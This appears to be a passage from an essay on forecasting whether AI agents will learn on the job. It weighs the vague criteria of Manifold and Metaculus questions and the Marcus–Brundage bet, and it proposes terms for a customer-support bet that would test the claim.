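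With under four weeks left, NO looks much more likely. Agents have become better at using their notes, but none of the tests described so far shows that this improvement came from a new idea that researchers widely accept.

### A significant advance, in one person's judgement

The third question, "A significant advance in continual learning", is one of dozens of entries in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* According to a clarification, the model should remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human", and shouldn't make the egregious memory errors that agents regularly made in the AI Village, a public project in which several agents work on shared goals. The list had 248 traders by June 2026, but that total covers all the entries and doesn't show how many traders had considered this one.

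The list's author plans to decide ambiguous cases around January 1, 2027. In mid-2026, a trader objected that it was unclear how anyone would know whether the criteria had been met. Someone had pointed to a benchmark that reports reward, gain and cost, almost certainly Continual Learning Bench, and the trader asked how high reward and gain would have to be, and how low cost. The criteria don't give thresholds, and they couldn't easily have taken them from that benchmark because it has no published human scores to define "like a human".

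People who trade on such an entry are partly forecasting the author's opinion. Another entry asks whether the author "will think" that agents have become significantly better at using computers, and its price on Manifold was 81% in April and 93% by June. The author's experience can mislead, too. On a question about whether GPT-4o would remain free, the author told a trader that it was still available, then discovered that the account in question had a paid subscription. The author corrected that mistake, but it will be harder to check whether an agent has a humanlike memory.

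### Two imagined agents

Suppose that two companies each release an agent in time for all three questions, and that both agents run on top-ten models.

The note-keeper has frozen weights. Over six months in an office, it writes lessons in its files, finds the right one when it needs it, and drops rules that no longer apply. By the end, it does the job as well as a person who started on the same day, and far better than a copy of itself with empty files.

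The weight-updater adjusts its parameters after every session, building on earlier adjustments. It can recall a few facts about its user, but it repeats mistakes the user has corrected, and after six months its work is barely better than on the first day.

| | Note-keeper | Weight-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Has it learned the job? | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Weight updates before 2028 | NO | YES |
| Breakthrough before 2027 | NO, unless its notes depend on a major new idea | Probably NO |
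| Significant advance in 2026 | Probably YES | Probably NO |

The continual learning objection would be wrong about the note-keeper and right about the weight-updater. The question with the most precise criteria would resolve the wrong way for both, while the vaguest question would resolve correctly for both. That is partly luck, because the 2026 entry is about remembering, and a weight-updater that never forgot a fact but also never got better at its work might well earn a YES. A vague question also gives traders little basis for predicting how its author will resolve it.

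Quoting the 57% as the chance that agents will soon learn on the job is therefore a mistake, and more traders wouldn't fix it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They could estimate probabilities for markets with few traders, but someone would still have to write a question that matches the objection.

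### Bets with named opponents

Nobody seems to have publicly bet real money against a named opponent on whether agents learn on the job, though people have made such bets on other questions about AI. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* tracks a bet whose conditions include scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks and a robot that can wash dishes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one side staked $5,000 against the other's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. The criteria include revenue thresholds, and the side betting against a crash has already asked for payment. People may not have bet on whether agents learn on the job because nobody regularly publishes how much an agent improved at a job, whereas revenue and benchmark scores are published anyway.

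A 2025 forecast on a fairly close subject shows the problem with vague criteria. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave about a 75% chance that, before February 2026, a new kind of model would match GPT-4's language ability with at least ten times fewer parameters. The model had to be inspired by research that includes models that keep learning while they run. Readers opened a Manifold market on a version of the claim, which traded at 12% and later at 9%. One reader pointed out that ordinary models already met the size condition if rumours about GPT-4's size were true. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the meaning of "inspired by", and on a broad reading any continual learning method might count. The author later thought the predictions less likely to come true, for reasons unrelated to the wording.

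*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announces the best-known bet between named people that touches on learning. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed the bet in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides who picks the charities. Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even.

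The fourth task on the list is to master the basics of almost any new video game "within a few minutes or ..." and solve original puzzles in it. No other task on the list so clearly requires learning by doing. But Brundage can win even if AI fails this task, because AI may fail two of the ten. Marcus would win if AI learned every game perfectly but failed to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and to make the discovery. The overall result will therefore be poor evidence about learning, though the judges' verdict on the fourth task could be useful if they publish it.

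Even that verdict would need careful interpretation, because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. The test would be fair if a team spent the ten weeks building software that helps an agent learn games in general, then tried it on games that nobody on the team had seen. But if the team spent the time preparing the agent for the particular games in the test, it would be building the sort of training that Patel says no employer has to build for a person.

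Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading, doesn't appear to have a question on continual learning itself, but it has one on this bet, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That left Brundage with 17%, when he needed 91% to break even at the agreed stakes. The estimate is almost two years old, and there is reason to distrust it because Todd found that most forecasters expected too little progress in the period that followed.

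### A bet that would test the objection

A better bet would measure the agent's work without specifying how it learns. The terms proposed below use customer support because contact centres hire constantly, so the bettors wouldn't have to employ anyone, and because one company gets enough questions in a week for a decent sample. The test takes nine weeks, which makes it much cheaper than the six-month trial.

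| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | An agent on public sale learns a support job and ends up about as good at it as people who started on the same day. |
| Task | The agent and ten new hires answer written questions from a software company's customers for eight weeks. In the ninth week the agent answers 400 new questions, and each hire answers 40 of them. |
| Learning | The model version stays fixed. The agent may use notes, retrieval or automatic weight updates, but nobody edits its notes or picks its training examples. Supervisors give it as much feedback as they give each hire. |
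| Control | A copy of the agent, with the documents it had on the first day and nothing it has learned since, answers the same 400 questions. |
| Threshold | The agent's share of acceptable answers is at least 10 percentage points above the copy's and no more than 5 points below the hires'. |
| Judge | Three supervisors whom both bettors have approved mark every answer without knowing who wrote it, and the majority decides. |
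| Date | The ninth week ends by December 31, 2028. |

The threshold must require both improvement and a minimum final score. Otherwise an agent could win by being excellent from the first day without learning anything, or by improving from terrible to poor. The agent also needs room to improve, so the bettors should test a fresh copy on 100 old questions beforehand and choose another company if it gets more than 80% right. Normalized gain would be a worse threshold because it is unstable near the maximum score.

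Luck is unlikely to produce the ten-point gain. If the experienced agent and the copy get different verdicts on 30% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.054

or about five points, so an agent that had learned nothing would almost never appear to have gained ten. The comparison with people is less certain. One hire who scores 20 points above the others raises the group's average by two points, and there are only ten of them.

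Kokotajlo should be happy to bet on this, since it is a much narrower claim than the one he gives even odds of coming true by the end of 2028. Patel might fairly decline, because support work depends heavily on facts that somebody can write down. He could expect notes to be enough for that work and still doubt that they will ever produce a good video editor. He could ask for the same terms with a different task, such as choosing clips for a channel. Collecting 400 examples would take longer, but he would find it much harder to dismiss an agent that passed.

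If no company agrees to host the test by the deadline, both sides should get their money back. Marcus and Brundage instead let their judges credit AI with a task that is feasible but that no system has yet attempted. That wouldn't work here, because the bettors disagree about whether an agent would have learned the job. But a refund gives whoever expects to lose a reason to stall, so the bettors should find a company before they agree on the stakes.
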